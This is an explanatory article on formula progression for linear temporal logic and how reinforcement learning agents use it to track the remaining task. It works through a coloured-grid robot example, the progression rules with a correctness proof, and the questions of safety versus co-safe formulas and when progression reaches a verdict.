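# Formula progression for linear temporal logic and its use in reinforcement learning

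## What are labelled observations and temporal logic formulas?

Formula progression keeps track of a task that unfolds over time. After every observation, it rewrites the task's specification, which is written in a language called linear temporal logic, to describe only what still has to happen. Fahiem Bacchus and Froduald Kabanza developed the method in the 1990s to help planning programs discard hopeless plans early. Researchers later applied it to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. The rewritten specification serves as the agent's memory of how much of the task it has completed.

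Suppose someone tells a robot on a grid of coloured squares to reach a red square without touching a blue one on the way, and then to reach a green square. Some time later, the robot is standing on a white square. If it has already reached red without touching blue, it should head for green, and blue squares no longer matter. If it has touched neither colour, it should head for red and avoid blue. If it touched blue before reaching red, it has failed, and no later move can change that. What the robot should do next therefore depends on its past as well as its position. Most of that past is irrelevant, including how many steps it took and which white squares it crossed. Separating the part that matters from the rest requires an exact vocabulary for what happens at each step and an exact language for the task.

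### Propositions, labels and traces

A proposition is a named yes-or-no fact about the current moment. The robot's task needs three propositions: r for "the robot is on a red square", and b and g for blue and green. A label, written σ, is the set of propositions that are true at one time step. On a white square the label is the empty set ∅, and on a red square it is {r}. Three propositions allow 2³ = 8 different labels, including {r, b}, which can occur only where red and blue overlap. The trace is the sequence of labels over time, σ₀, σ₁, σ₂ and so on.

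A labelling function produces the labels from the state of the environment. *LTL2Action* (Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues, 2021), a paper on agents that follow temporal logic instructions, compares this function to a collection of event detectors that fire when their propositions hold. In a simulator, the detectors can be very simple. *SpecRLBench* (Guo, İşik and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of navigation and robot-arm tasks, computes the navigation labels by checking the agent's position against coloured regions, and the arm's labels from contact information.

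Papers differ over the detector's inputs. *Teaching Multiple Tasks to an RL Agent using LTL* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) defines it on states alone, as L(s). Vaezipoor and colleagues add the agent's chosen action, L(s, a), and *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) adds the next state as well. The choice hardly matters for coloured squares, but it does when a proposition names something the agent does, such as opening a window, because a single state in which the window is open does not show who opened it or when.

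A label discards almost everything about the state, so, as Toro Icarte and colleagues point out, the person writing the task does not need to know how the agent represents the world internally. But a robot whose detectors cannot tell a red square from an orange one cannot receive the right reward for a task that depends on the difference. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* explicitly requires the labels to preserve enough of the history to determine the reward. The definitions below also assume that the detector never makes mistakes, which is not true of real sensors.

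### Linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is propositional logic with extra operators for time. It is "linear" because it treats time as a single line of steps and not as a tree of possible futures. Vardi (2008), in *From Church and Prior to PSL*, recounts that the philosopher Arthur Prior worked out a logic of tenses in the 1950s while thinking about free will and foreknowledge. Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, then proposed using temporal logic to prove programs correct. Pnueli was especially interested in programs such as operating systems, for which halting is an abnormal event. This explains why LTL formulas describe infinite traces, which seems odd for a robot whose task ends.

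The grammar is short. If p is any proposition, and φ and ψ are any formulas, then the formulas of LTL are

φ ::= p | ¬φ | φ ∧ ψ | X φ | φ U ψ

where ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", X means "next" and U means "until". Everything else is an abbreviation. "Or" and "if … then" come from the usual definitions: φ ∨ ψ stands for ¬(¬φ ∧ ¬ψ), and φ → ψ stands for ¬φ ∨ ψ. The constant true stands for p ∨ ¬p, and false for its negation. F φ ("eventually φ") abbreviates true U φ, and G φ ("always φ") abbreviates ¬F ¬φ, meaning that φ never fails.

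A formula is true or false at a particular step of a particular trace. A proposition p holds at step i when p belongs to the label σᵢ. The formula ¬φ holds at step i when φ does not, and φ ∧ ψ holds when both parts do. The temporal operators look further along the trace:

| Formula | Holds at step i exactly when | Example and plain reading |
|---|---|---|
| X φ | φ holds at step i + 1 | X r: the robot is on red at the next step |
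| φ U ψ | ψ holds at some step j ≥ i, and φ holds at every step k with i ≤ k < j | ¬b U r: the robot reaches red, and stays off blue until it does |
| F φ | φ holds at some step j ≥ i | F g: the robot is on green now or at some later step |
| G φ | φ holds at every step j ≥ i | G ¬b: the robot is never on blue from now on |

A trace satisfies a formula when the formula holds at step 0.

Two conventions in the table differ from everyday English. One is that the future includes the present, so F g is already true when the robot is standing on green. Pnueli deliberately changed this from the tense logic he was borrowing. Likewise, φ U ψ is true if ψ holds now, whether or not φ ever held. Vardi contrasts this with the "strict" until of the logician Hans Kamp, which depends only on steps after the present one. Strict until makes X unnecessary, because "false until φ" already means that φ holds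 at the next step, since false can't hold at any step in between. With Pnueli's version, the language needs X as a separate operator.

The other convention is that U requires the formula on its right to hold at some point. A robot that avoids blue forever but never reaches red therefore does not satisfy ¬b U r. This differs from everyday English, where "don't enter the room until I call" is compatible with the call never coming.

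Nesting operators lets a formula express order. F r ∧ F g requires visits to red and green in either order, while F(r ∧ F g) requires a visit to red with a visit to green at that step or later. G(b → F g) requires that whenever blue is visited, green is visited at that step or later. G F g requires that at every step, green is visited then or later. This means visiting green infinitely often, so the task can't be completed in a finite number of steps. Guo and colleagues include tasks of this kind in their benchmark, such as visiting blue and green forever while never touching yellow or magenta.

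### The running example

The robot's task from the beginning of this section can now be written as

¬b U (r ∧ F g)

The negation applies to b alone, so the formula means that the robot must stay off blue until a step at which it is on red and will reach green at that step or later. Tasks of this form are common in current work. In one of their two-robot tasks, Guo and colleagues require the first robot to avoid magenta and yellow until it reaches blue, and then to reach green. The other robot has a similar task with the colours exchanged.

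Take a robot that starts on white, reaches red, crosses blue, reaches green and then stays on white squares for good. To decide whether its trace satisfies the formula, evaluate the small parts at every step and then the whole:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | ∅ | {r} | {b} | {g} | ∅ |
| F g | true | true | true | true | false |
| r ∧ F g | false | true | false | false | false |
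| ¬b | true | true | false | true | true |
| ¬b U (r ∧ F g) | **true** | true | false | false | false |

The entry at step 0 determines whether the trace satisfies the formula. The definition of U requires a step j at which r ∧ F g holds, with ¬b holding at every earlier step. Step 1 meets both conditions, because r ∧ F g holds there and the robot was on white at step 0, the only earlier step. The trace therefore satisfies the formula. The blue square at step 2 doesn't matter, because ¬b only has to hold before step 1.

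Swapping red and blue gives the labels ∅, {b}, {r}, {g}, followed by ∅ forever. The robot visits each colour the same number of times as before, but r ∧ F g now holds only at step 2. Step 2 is therefore the only candidate for j, which requires ¬b to hold at steps 0 and 1. The robot is on blue at step 1, so the trace does not satisfy the formula. The formula does hold at step 2, so a robot that considered only the labels from step 2 onward would wrongly conclude that it had satisfied the formula.

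The definition of U requires φ to hold only at the steps before j, so ¬b does not have to hold at step j, where r ∧ F g becomes true. A robot whose labels are ∅, {r, b}, {g} therefore satisfies the task, even though it reached red and blue at the same step. This cannot happen in the grid, where no square has two colours, but it can happen in the SpecRLBench variants with moving regions, which may overlap for a while and then separate. The formula ¬b U (r ∧ ¬b ∧ F g) rules it out.

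The English instruction was also ambiguous. Some people would take "without touching blue" to cover the walk to green as well. Vaezipoor and colleagues write a task of that stricter kind as F(r ∧ F g) ∧ G ¬b, which forbids blue at all times, even after the robot has reached green. The formula ¬b U (r ∧ (¬b U g)) is less strict and forbids blue only until the robot reaches green. The trace in the table satisfies the running example but neither of these formulas. Translating the instruction into LTL requires choosing one of the three formulas, but LTL offers no way to tell which one the speaker meant.

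### Decisions and rewards

So far the formula only separates traces that satisfy it from those that do not, but a learning agent needs a quantity to maximise. The usual framework for this is the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability p(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward, which is a number the agent receives at each step. On the grid, the state is the robot's square, the actions are its moves, and the probabilities account for wheels that sometimes slip. In reinforcement learning, the agent does not know the probabilities or the reward function in advance and has to learn about them by acting.

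A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It gives, for each state, an action or a probability for each action. The agent looks for a policy that makes the expected discounted return as large as possible, where the return from step t is

rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t (the subscript distinguishes it from the proposition r) and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps from now counts for about 0.35, and one twenty steps from now for about 0.12, so the agent has a reason to collect rewards sooner. *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that without discounting, an agent that collects rewards forever could have an infinite return. Discounting keeps the sum finite. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 10.

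The "Markov" in MDP refers to the assumption that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. This is why a policy can be based on the current state alone.

The robot's task violates the assumption. Vaezipoor and colleagues give the agent a reward of 1 when the labels so far guarantee that the trace satisfies the formula, −1 when they guarantee that it does not, and 0 otherwise. The same move onto the same green square therefore earns 1 if the robot has already visited red as the formula requires, and 0 if it has yet to reach red. A reward that depends on the history is non-Markovian, and an MDP with such a reward function in place of the ordinary one is a non-Markovian reward decision process. The robot's movement is still Markovian.

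Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove argued in *Rewarding Behaviors* (1996) that the Markov assumption is often inappropriate, especially for rewards. In *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (2006), Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues give the example of a care robot that should make sure a patient takes a pill exactly once every eight hours. The robot's reward for handing over a pill should depend on when the patient took the last one.

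Thiébaux and colleagues also give a small example with two states, where a proposition p is false in one and true in the other. The agent can move back and forth between them, and it earns a reward only the first time p becomes true. When the agent reaches the p-state again, it is in the same state as before but earns no reward. Storing one extra bit, which records whether p has been true before, solves this problem. The two states become four, the reward depends only on which of the four the agent is in, and ordinary solution methods apply again.

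One could treat the coloured squares the same way. The robot would need to remember whether it is still looking for red, has reached red and must still visit green, has finished, or has failed. Someone who understands the task can quickly list these possibilities. But Thiébaux and colleagues warn that designing the extra memory by hand can be very difficult in general, and an agent that receives a new formula in every episode cannot rely on a person to do it each time. Storing the whole history would be safe but very wasteful, because four possible moves per step give about a trillion different sequences after twenty steps.

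A better memory would record what the rest of the trace must satisfy, given what the robot has seen so far. In the running example, after the labels ∅, {r}, only F g remains to be satisfied. After ∅, {b}, no continuation can satisfy the formula. After ∅ alone, the rest of the trace must satisfy the original formula. Formula progression computes this remaining requirement mechanically for any formula, one label at a time.

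## How is the remaining obligation computed after each observation?

An LTL formula combines requirements on the current label with requirements on later ones. Progression evaluates the requirements on the current label and rewrites the rest to apply from the next step onwards. For example, X r requires red at the next step, so one step later the remaining requirement is r. The formula G ¬b forbids blue from now on. If the current label contains b, the robot has failed and the result is false. Otherwise the result is G ¬b again.

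### The rules

Bacchus and Kabanza (2000), in *Using temporal logics to express search control knowledge for planning*, gave a rule for each operator. With prog(σ, φ) standing for the formula φ progressed through the label σ, the rules are:

| Formula | Result of progressing it through σ |
|---|---|
| p | true if p ∈ σ, otherwise false |
| ¬φ | ¬prog(σ, φ) |
| φ ∧ ψ | prog(σ, φ) ∧ prog(σ, ψ) |
| φ ∨ ψ | prog(σ, φ) ∨ prog(σ, ψ) |
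| X φ | φ |
| φ U ψ | prog(σ, ψ) ∨ (prog(σ, φ) ∧ (φ U ψ)) |
| F φ | prog(σ, φ) ∨ F φ |
| G φ | prog(σ, φ) ∧ G φ |

The constants true and false progress to themselves. The rules are applied from the whole formula inwards to its propositions, which the label turns into true or false. The rule for X φ stops before that point, removing X and leaving φ unchanged, because φ only has to hold at the next step and the current label doesn't affect whether it does.

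The rule for U looks arbitrary at first, but it follows from the definition. Let j be the step at which the definition requires ψ to hold. If j is the current step, then ψ holds now. If j is later, then φ holds now and the whole until-formula holds again at the next step. This gives the law

φ U ψ = ψ ∨ (φ ∧ X(φ U ψ))

The only U that the law adds on the right-hand side is underneath an X, so the rules for ∨, ∧ and X are enough to progress it:

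prog(σ, φ U ψ) = prog(σ, ψ) ∨ (prog(σ, φ) ∧ prog(σ, X(φ U ψ)))
= prog(σ, ψ) ∨ (prog(σ, φ) ∧ (φ U ψ))

F φ abbreviates true U φ. Putting true on the left of the U rule gives prog(σ, φ) ∨ (true ∧ F φ), which is prog(σ, φ) ∨ F φ. G φ abbreviates ¬F ¬φ, so its rule comes from negating the result for F ¬φ:

prog(σ, G φ) = ¬(¬prog(σ, φ) ∨ F ¬φ) = prog(σ, φ) ∧ ¬F ¬φ = prog(σ, φ) ∧ G φ

This is why papers list different numbers of rules for the same operation. Toro Icarte and colleagues give rules only for propositions, ¬, ∧, X and U, from which the others follow. Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues (2026), in *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions*, also list F and G. Esparza and Křetínský (2014), in *From LTL to Deterministic Automata*, use a different name for the operation, af(φ, w), read as "φ after w". They allow negation only directly in front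 of a proposition, so they have no general rule for ¬ and need separate rules for ∨ and G.

Applying the rules literally produces formulas full of the constants true and false. Bacchus and Kabanza therefore simplify during progression, replacing false ∧ φ with false, true ∧ φ with φ, ¬true with false and ¬false with true. For disjunction, true ∨ φ becomes true and false ∨ φ becomes φ. Simplifying early also saves work, since a program that has progressed one half of a conjunction to false can skip the other half.

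Their version of the logic can refer to objects, which robots on coloured squares don't need. A formula can require, for example, that every block now on the table stays there forever. If blocks A and B are on the table, progression turns "every block" into a conjunction with one part per block, which simplifies to G ontable(A) ∧ G ontable(B). Because this formula names only A and B, it allows blocks put on the table later to be removed. The method works only when finitely many objects qualify, since otherwise the conjunction would be infinitely long.

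### Why the rules are correct

Bacchus and Kabanza proved that progression loses nothing (their Theorem 4.3). For every trace σ₀, σ₁, σ₂, …, every step i and every formula φ,

φ holds at step i exactly when prog(σᵢ, φ) holds at step i + 1.

The proof is by induction on the structure of the formula. It establishes the claim first for propositions and then for each larger formula, using the induction hypothesis that the claim holds for the formula's parts at every step of the trace.

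Progressing a proposition p through σᵢ gives the formula true if p ∈ σᵢ and false otherwise. Since true holds at every step and false holds at none, the result holds at step i + 1 exactly when p holds at step i.

The formula ¬φ holds at step i exactly when φ does not. By the induction hypothesis, φ does not hold at step i exactly when prog(σᵢ, φ) does not hold at step i + 1, which is exactly when ¬prog(σᵢ, φ) holds at step i + 1. The argument for φ ∧ ψ is the same, with the hypothesis applied to both φ and ψ.

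The rule for X φ returns φ. This is correct because, by definition, X φ holds at step i exactly when φ holds at step i + 1.

For φ U ψ, the two directions need separate arguments. Suppose first that φ U ψ holds at step i. Then ψ holds at some step j ≥ i, and φ holds at every step k with i ≤ k < j.

- If j = i, then ψ holds at step i. By the induction hypothesis, prog(σᵢ, ψ) holds at step i + 1, and so does the whole result, because prog(σᵢ, ψ) is one side of its "or".
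- If j > i, then φ holds at step i, so prog(σᵢ, φ) holds at step i + 1 by the induction hypothesis. Moreover, j is at least i + 1, and φ holds at every step from i + 1 up to but not including j. By definition, φ U ψ therefore holds at step i + 1. Together these make up the other side of the "or".

Now suppose that prog(σᵢ, φ U ψ) holds at step i + 1. If prog(σᵢ, ψ) holds there, then ψ holds at step i by the induction hypothesis, and j = i satisfies the definition of φ U ψ. Otherwise, prog(σᵢ, φ) and φ U ψ both hold at step i + 1. Then φ holds at step i by the induction hypothesis, and there is some j ≥ i + 1 such that ψ holds at j and φ holds at every step from i + 1 to j − 1. Since φ also holds at step i, the same j satisfies the definition of φ U ψ at step i. This completes the proof, because ∨, F and G are abbreviations whose rules follow from the ones already covered.

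The proof isn't circular even though φ U ψ reappears in its own result, because the induction hypothesis is applied only to the smaller formulas φ and ψ. The copy of φ U ψ stays unchanged until the next label arrives. A program that applies the rules always finishes because it, too, recurses only on smaller formulas.

Repeating the step extends the theorem to any number of labels. Let φ₀ be the original task and let φₙ₊₁ = prog(σₙ, φₙ). The trace satisfies φ₀ exactly when φₙ holds at step n. Esparza and Křetínský state this result for any finite sequence of labels w followed by any infinite continuation w′. The combined trace satisfies φ exactly when w′ alone satisfies af(φ, w). An agent that keeps φₙ can therefore discard the past labels without losing any information relevant to the task.

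Computers have checked versions of this proof. Kosaian, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Formalizing MLTL Formula Progression in Isabelle/HOL*, used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to verify progression for mission-time LTL. In this variant, which aerospace engineers use to monitor spacecraft and drones, traces are finite and every temporal operator carries a time window. The formula φ U[a,b] ψ requires ψ to hold at some point between a and b steps from now, and φ to hold from a steps ahead until then. The rule for U becomes a countdown:

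| Window | Result of progressing φ U[a,b] ψ through σ |
|---|---|
| 0 < a ≤ b | φ U[a−1,b−1] ψ |
| 0 = a < b | prog(σ, ψ) ∨ (prog(σ, φ) ∧ (φ U[0,b−1] ψ)) |
| a = b = 0 | prog(σ, ψ) |

The earlier hand proofs for this variant contained mistakes. The counterpart of the theorem above fails when progression consumes the whole trace, because in mission-time LTL the empty trace satisfies some odd formulas, including G[0,1] false. Another theorem lacked the condition that the trace be long enough to determine whether the formula holds. Its original proof took six lines, and the verified one takes about 1,000 lines of code. Both mistakes involve the end of the trace, so they do not carry over to ordinary LTL, where traces are infinite. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026) verified the single-step result for full LTL in both directions, also in Isabelle/HOL, in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*.

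### The running example, label by label

Write T for the robot's task, ¬b U (r ∧ F g). Applying the rules to T without yet choosing a label gives

prog(σ, T) = (prog(σ, r) ∧ (prog(σ, g) ∨ F g)) ∨ (¬prog(σ, b) ∧ T)

From here on, progressing T only requires replacing prog(σ, r), prog(σ, g) and prog(σ, b) with true or false. On the first trace from the previous section, the calculation goes as follows:

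| Step | Label | Formula before | What the rules give | After removing constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ∅ | T | (false ∧ (false ∨ F g)) ∨ (¬false ∧ T) | T |
| 1 | {r} | T | (true ∧ (false ∨ F g)) ∨ (¬false ∧ T) | F g ∨ T |
| 2 | {b} | F g ∨ T | (false ∨ F g) ∨ ((false ∧ (false ∨ F g)) ∨ (¬true ∧ T)) | F g |
| 3 | {g} | F g | true ∨ F g | true |

The white square changes nothing, and the green square completes the task. The surprise is at step 1. After reaching red, the robot only has to reach green, so one would expect F g. The rules give F g ∨ T, or in full

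F g ∨ (¬b U (r ∧ F g))

The extra part is there because the definition of U allows any suitable step to serve as j. The robot could count the red square it is standing on, which leaves F g, or ignore that square and count a later red one, which leaves T. Any trace that satisfies T contains a step at which r ∧ F g holds, so it reaches green at that step or later. T therefore implies F g, and F g ∨ T is equivalent to F g.

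The rules for constants don't produce this simplification, because neither F g nor T is a constant. Propositional logic isn't enough either. It treats F g and T as unrelated statements, so it allows F g to be false while T is true, and in that case F g ∨ T differs from F g. Ruling out that case requires the meanings of U and F. Esparza and Křetínský merge formulas only when propositional logic proves them equivalent, so they would keep F g ∨ T and F g separate.

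Published examples tend to skip the simplification step. Vaezipoor and colleagues write that F(r ∧ F g) progresses to F g as soon as the robot reaches red (r). The progression rules alone give F g ∨ F(r ∧ F g), which is equivalent to F g because F(r ∧ F g) implies F g. Abate and colleagues likewise shorten the result for F(r ∧ F G y), where y stands for yellow, to F G y. In practice, Vaezipoor and colleagues simplify the formula after every step with Spot, a software library for temporal logic.

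The redundant T is harmless in the table because it disappears at step 2, when the robot crosses blue. If the robot had gone straight from red to green, the formula would still have progressed to true. But a robot that waits on white squares after reaching red keeps F g ∨ T indefinitely, and if it steps on red again, the constant rules leave it with the longer formula F g ∨ (F g ∨ T).

If the robot is on blue at the very first step, the label is {b} and the rules give

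(false ∧ (false ∨ F g)) ∨ (¬true ∧ T) = false

No later label can change this, because false progresses to false.

If red and blue overlap and the first label is {r, b}, the rules give

(true ∧ (false ∨ F g)) ∨ (¬true ∧ T) = F g

The robot has met the requirement to reach red, and ¬b did not have to hold at that step. This time there is no redundant T, because being on blue rules out waiting for a later red square. The stricter formula ¬b U (r ∧ ¬b ∧ F g) progresses to false on the same label, because both sides of its "or" now contain ¬true.

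The table below covers all eight possible labels:

| Label | prog(σ, T) after removing constants |
|---|---|
| ∅ or {g} | T |
| {r} | F g ∨ T, equivalent to F g |
| {r, b} | F g |
| {r, g} or {r, b, g} | true |
| {b} or {b, g} | false |

Visiting green too early has no effect, while an overlap of red and green completes the task in a single step.

### Standing rules that create new duties

The formulas in the running example only shrink or stay the same once redundant parts are gone. Other formulas can acquire new requirements along the way. Bacchus and Kabanza give the example of a rule that whenever block A is on block B, A must be clear at the next step, meaning that nothing is on top of it. With p for "A is on B" and q for "A is clear", the rule is G(p → X q). Since p → X q stands for ¬p ∨ X q, progression gives

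prog(σ, G(p → X q)) = (¬prog(σ, p) ∨ q) ∧ G(p → X q)

If p is not in the label, the bracket becomes true and the formula stays the same. If p is in the label, the bracket becomes q, and the result is

q ∧ G(p → X q)

The remaining obligation is now q ∧ G(p → X q), which combines the original rule with a requirement that q hold at the next step. If the next label is {q}, q progresses to true and only G(p → X q) remains. If the next label is {p, q}, the agent meets the requirement, but p creates the same requirement for the following step, so the formula is again q ∧ G(p → X q). If the next label lacks q, the formula progresses to false. The formula records whether A was on B one step ago, which is the only fact about the past that the rule depends on.

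### When to read the first label

The theorem describes a trace that starts with σ₀ but leaves out the agent's actions, so a program has to fix the order of labels and actions. If labels describe states, the first label is available before the agent acts. Bacchus and Kabanza's planner progresses its formula through the initial situation before considering any action, and stops immediately if the result is false. Toro Icarte and colleagues do the same at the start of each learning episode. Under this convention, a robot that starts on red already has F g as its remaining task when it chooses its first move.

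Vaezipoor and colleagues use labels L(s, a) that depend on the action, so there is no first label until the agent has chosen its first action. A robot that starts on red therefore makes that choice while its formula is still T. This does not put it at a disadvantage, because it can see that it is on red, and the state, the action and T together determine the next formula.

When the detectors ignore the action, both conventions produce the same trace and verdict, but the verdict comes one step later with L(s, a) than with state labels. A robot that completes its task by moving onto green receives its reward for that move with state labels, but for its next action with L(s, a), which multiplies the reward's discounted value by γ.

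Either convention works if the program follows it consistently. A common way to go wrong is to use state labels but progress the formula only after each action, through the label of the new state. The program then never reads σ₀ and tests whether the task holds at step 1. By the definition of X, φ holds at step 1 exactly when X φ holds at step 0, so the program has replaced the task φ with X φ. The opposite mistake is to progress the formula through the initial label at the start and then, after the first action, through the same label again. The task X r shows the effect of each:

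| Program | Trace it evaluates | When the robot must be on red to satisfy X r |
|---|---|---|
| Reads every label once | σ₀, σ₁, σ₂, … | after one move |
| Skips the first label | σ₁, σ₂, σ₃, … | after two moves |
| Reads the first label twice | σ₀, σ₀, σ₁, … | before it moves |

Skipping the first label can also affect formulas without X. A robot that starts on blue has already failed T, but a program that ignores σ₀ lets it continue and may later reward it. Reading the first label twice never changes the truth of a formula without X, because U, F and G do not count steps, but it can give the wrong result for the standing rule G(p → X q). On the labels {p}, {q}, the agent satisfies the rule, but a program that reads {p} twice checks for q in the second {p} and returns false. Testing X r on the labels ∅, {r}, ∅ detects both mistakes, since the correct answer is true and either faulty program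 returns false.

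## When does progression reach a final verdict?

The robot's task T, which is ¬b U (r ∧ F g), progressed to true once the robot had reached red and then green, and to false when the robot started on blue. Both results are final. If the robot stays on white squares, T progresses to T at every step and never reaches a verdict. Some formulas never progress to true or false on any trace. Others are certain to be true or false before the first label, but applying the progression rules and simplifying constants is not enough to detect this.

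### Good and bad prefixes

A finite trace is a good prefix of a formula if every infinite trace that begins with it satisfies the formula, and a bad prefix if none does. For T, the labels ∅, {r}, {g} form a good prefix and {b} is a bad one. The labels ∅, ∅, ∅ are neither, because the robot can still succeed or fail. Adding labels to the end of a good prefix gives another good prefix, and the same is true of bad prefixes.

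This gives LTL a three-valued semantics on finite traces. A formula is true on its good prefixes, false on its bad prefixes and undecided on all others. Researchers in runtime verification, who check running programs against specifications, call this semantics LTL₃.

In the three-valued semantics, the values of two formulas don't always determine the value of their disjunction, which Amjad and colleagues illustrate with formulas like these. Before any label has arrived, F r and F ¬r are both undecided, but F r ∨ F ¬r is true, because the first label either contains r or doesn't. F r and F g are also both undecided, and so is F r ∨ F g. A truth table for "or" would therefore need two different answers for "undecided or undecided". Progression avoids the problem because it keeps the formulas themselves and not just their values.

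### Co-safe and safety formulas

A formula is co-safe if every trace that satisfies it has a good prefix, so success is always certain after finitely many steps. It is a safety formula if every trace that violates it has a bad prefix, so failure is always certain after finitely many steps. A formula φ is therefore co-safe exactly when ¬φ is a safety formula. Program verifiers value safety formulas because a tool can search for finite bad prefixes instead of infinite violations, as *Model Checking of Safety Properties* (Kupferman and Vardi, 2010) explains.

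A formula is guaranteed to be co-safe if negation appears only directly in front of propositions and the only temporal operators are X, U and F. Toro Icarte and colleagues, who give their agents only co-safe tasks, state this test. The condition on negation is needed because ¬F q uses no temporal operator except F, yet it means G ¬q, and no finite trace can guarantee that q will never happen.

*Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)* (Shah, Li and Shah, 2020) gives the matching test for safety formulas, which allows X, G and the operator R ("release") but not U or F. The formula φ R ψ requires ψ to hold up to and including the first step at which φ holds, or forever if φ never holds. So r R ¬b requires the robot to stay off blue until it has reached red, without requiring it to reach red. This is close to the everyday meaning of "don't enter the room until I call", which ¬b U r failed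 to capture.

Any formula that passes one of these tests has the corresponding property, but some formulas that have the property fail. For example, G(r ∨ ¬r) fails the test for co-safety because it contains G, but it is true on every trace, so even the empty trace is a good prefix. An exact test is computationally hard. Bacchus and Kabanza note that deciding whether an LTL formula is a safety formula is PSPACE-complete, and by negation the same holds for co-safety. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest problems solvable with memory polynomial in the input size, and no known algorithm solves them in polynomial time.

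The table applies the definitions to six formulas.

| Formula | Plain reading | Type | Verdicts progression can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| F p | p happens at some point | co-safe | true only |
| ¬q U p | p happens, and q does not happen before it | co-safe | both |
| G ¬q | q never happens | safety | false only |
| F p ∧ G ¬q | p happens at some point, and q never does | neither | false only |
| G F r | r happens infinitely often | neither | neither |
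| F G y | from some point on, y always holds | neither | neither |

Progression can never reduce F p to false, because p may always come later. It reduces ¬q U p to false if q happens before p, but ¬q U p isn't a safety formula, because a trace on which neither p nor q ever happens violates it and progression never reaches a verdict.

The formula F p ∧ G ¬q combines a goal with a permanent prohibition. Once p has happened, G ¬q remains, and progression can only leave it unchanged or make it false. The strict version of the robot's task, F(r ∧ F g) ∧ G ¬b, has the same form, so an agent rewarded only when the formula becomes true would never earn a reward.

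Toro Icarte and colleagues avoid this problem by replacing the permanent prohibition with one that lasts until the goal, as in ¬q U p. Shah and colleagues keep the permanent prohibition but give the agent a reward of 1 when the residual formula is either true or a pure safety formula such as G ¬q, and −1 when it is false. This makes sense only because their task ends when the agent receives this reward. If the task continued, the agent could collect its reward and then do what the formula forbids.

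G F r has neither good nor bad prefixes. After any finite trace, the robot could stay on red forever and satisfy the formula, or stay on white forever and violate it. Progression shows the same thing:

- If the label contains r, the result is true ∧ G F r, which simplifies to G F r.
- If it does not, the result is F r ∧ G F r, which is longer but equivalent to G F r.

The residual formula always stays logically equivalent to the original, so the agent can't infer anything about its past from it. The same is true of F G y, and rewarding an agent for such tasks requires a mechanism beyond progression.

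Formulas of this kind are common. Amjad and colleagues give the example of a rule that every request must eventually receive an acknowledgement. This rule has the same form as G(b → F g), where the robot can still go to green no matter how long ago it visited blue. G(b → X g) adds a deadline, which makes it a safety formula. The robot violates it as soon as it fails to move from blue to green in one step.

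A verdict can also become impossible during progression. For example, G F g ∨ X r becomes true if the robot is on red at step 1. Otherwise only G F g remains, and no later label can decide it. Researchers call a finite trace "ugly" if no extension of it is a good or bad prefix. Safety and co-safe formulas have no ugly prefixes, so a verdict always remains possible for them, though progression may never reach one.

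### Why co-safe formulas reach true

Progressing a formula through a good prefix doesn't always give the constant true, because the rules may leave a complicated formula that is true on every trace. But if a formula passes the syntactic test for co-safety and holds at step i, progressing it through σᵢ, σᵢ₊₁ and so on gives true after finitely many labels, even when the only simplifications used are the rules for removing constants.

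The proof is again by induction on the structure of the formula.

- A proposition or negated proposition that holds at step i becomes true after one label.
- If φ ∧ ψ holds, both parts do, and by the induction hypothesis each becomes true after some number of labels. The conjunction becomes true after the larger of the two numbers.
- If φ ∨ ψ holds, at least one part does. When that part becomes true, so does the whole.
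- If X φ holds at step i, one label turns it into φ, which holds at step i + 1 and therefore becomes true later.
- If φ U ψ holds, there is a step j ≥ i at which ψ holds, with φ holding at every step from i to j − 1. One label gives prog(σᵢ, ψ) ∨ (prog(σᵢ, φ) ∧ (φ U ψ)). If j = i, the left side becomes true by the induction hypothesis. If j > i, then prog(σᵢ, φ) becomes true for the same reason, and the copy of φ U ψ faces the same situation with j one step closer. Repeating the argument j − i times brings it to the case j = i.

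F φ is equivalent to true U φ, so it needs no separate case. Removing constants early does not change the result, because true and false progress to themselves.

The argument fails for G. The rule for G φ gives prog(σ, φ) ∧ G φ, and the copy of G φ can disappear only if the left conjunct becomes false. This is why G(r ∨ ¬r) progresses to itself forever, although it is true on every trace. Exchanging the roles of true and false in the proof shows that if a formula passes the syntactic test for safety, every trace that violates it eventually progresses it to false.

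Progression may produce the constant true only after the formula is already certain to hold. Amjad and colleagues use the example (X a) ∨ (X ¬a), which is certain to hold even before the first label, since a either will or won't hold at step 1. The first label, whatever it is, turns the formula into a ∨ ¬a. A program that simplifies using propositional logic replaces this with true, one step late. A program that only removes constants needs another label, which turns a ∨ ¬a into true ∨ false or false ∨ true. Each further X in front of both a and ¬a adds another step of delay.

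A learning agent can usually tolerate such a delay because it still receives its reward, though discounting makes the reward slightly less valuable. However, progression may never detect a failure, even for co-safe formulas.

### Failures that progression misses

Bacchus and Kabanza showed that their planner never discards a plan that could still satisfy its formula. They also described two ways it can keep a plan that can no longer satisfy the formula.

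One reason progression may not reach a verdict is that the formula requires something that has become impossible in the environment. A plan may use up a resource that it needs later and cannot replace. In the robot's case, a door might lock behind it, with every green square on the other side. The residual formula F g stays the same because LTL is defined over all possible sequences of labels, including those the robot can no longer produce. The finite trace is not a bad prefix of F g, so "undecided" is the correct three-valued answer. Detecting that green is unreachable requires a model of the environment, which progression doesn't have.

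Bacchus and Kabanza suggest that the user can sometimes add a safety formula that forbids situations with no way back, such as entering the room with the locking door. Toro Icarte and colleagues instead end a learning episode when the agent reaches a dead end in the environment, as well as when it satisfies or violates the formula.

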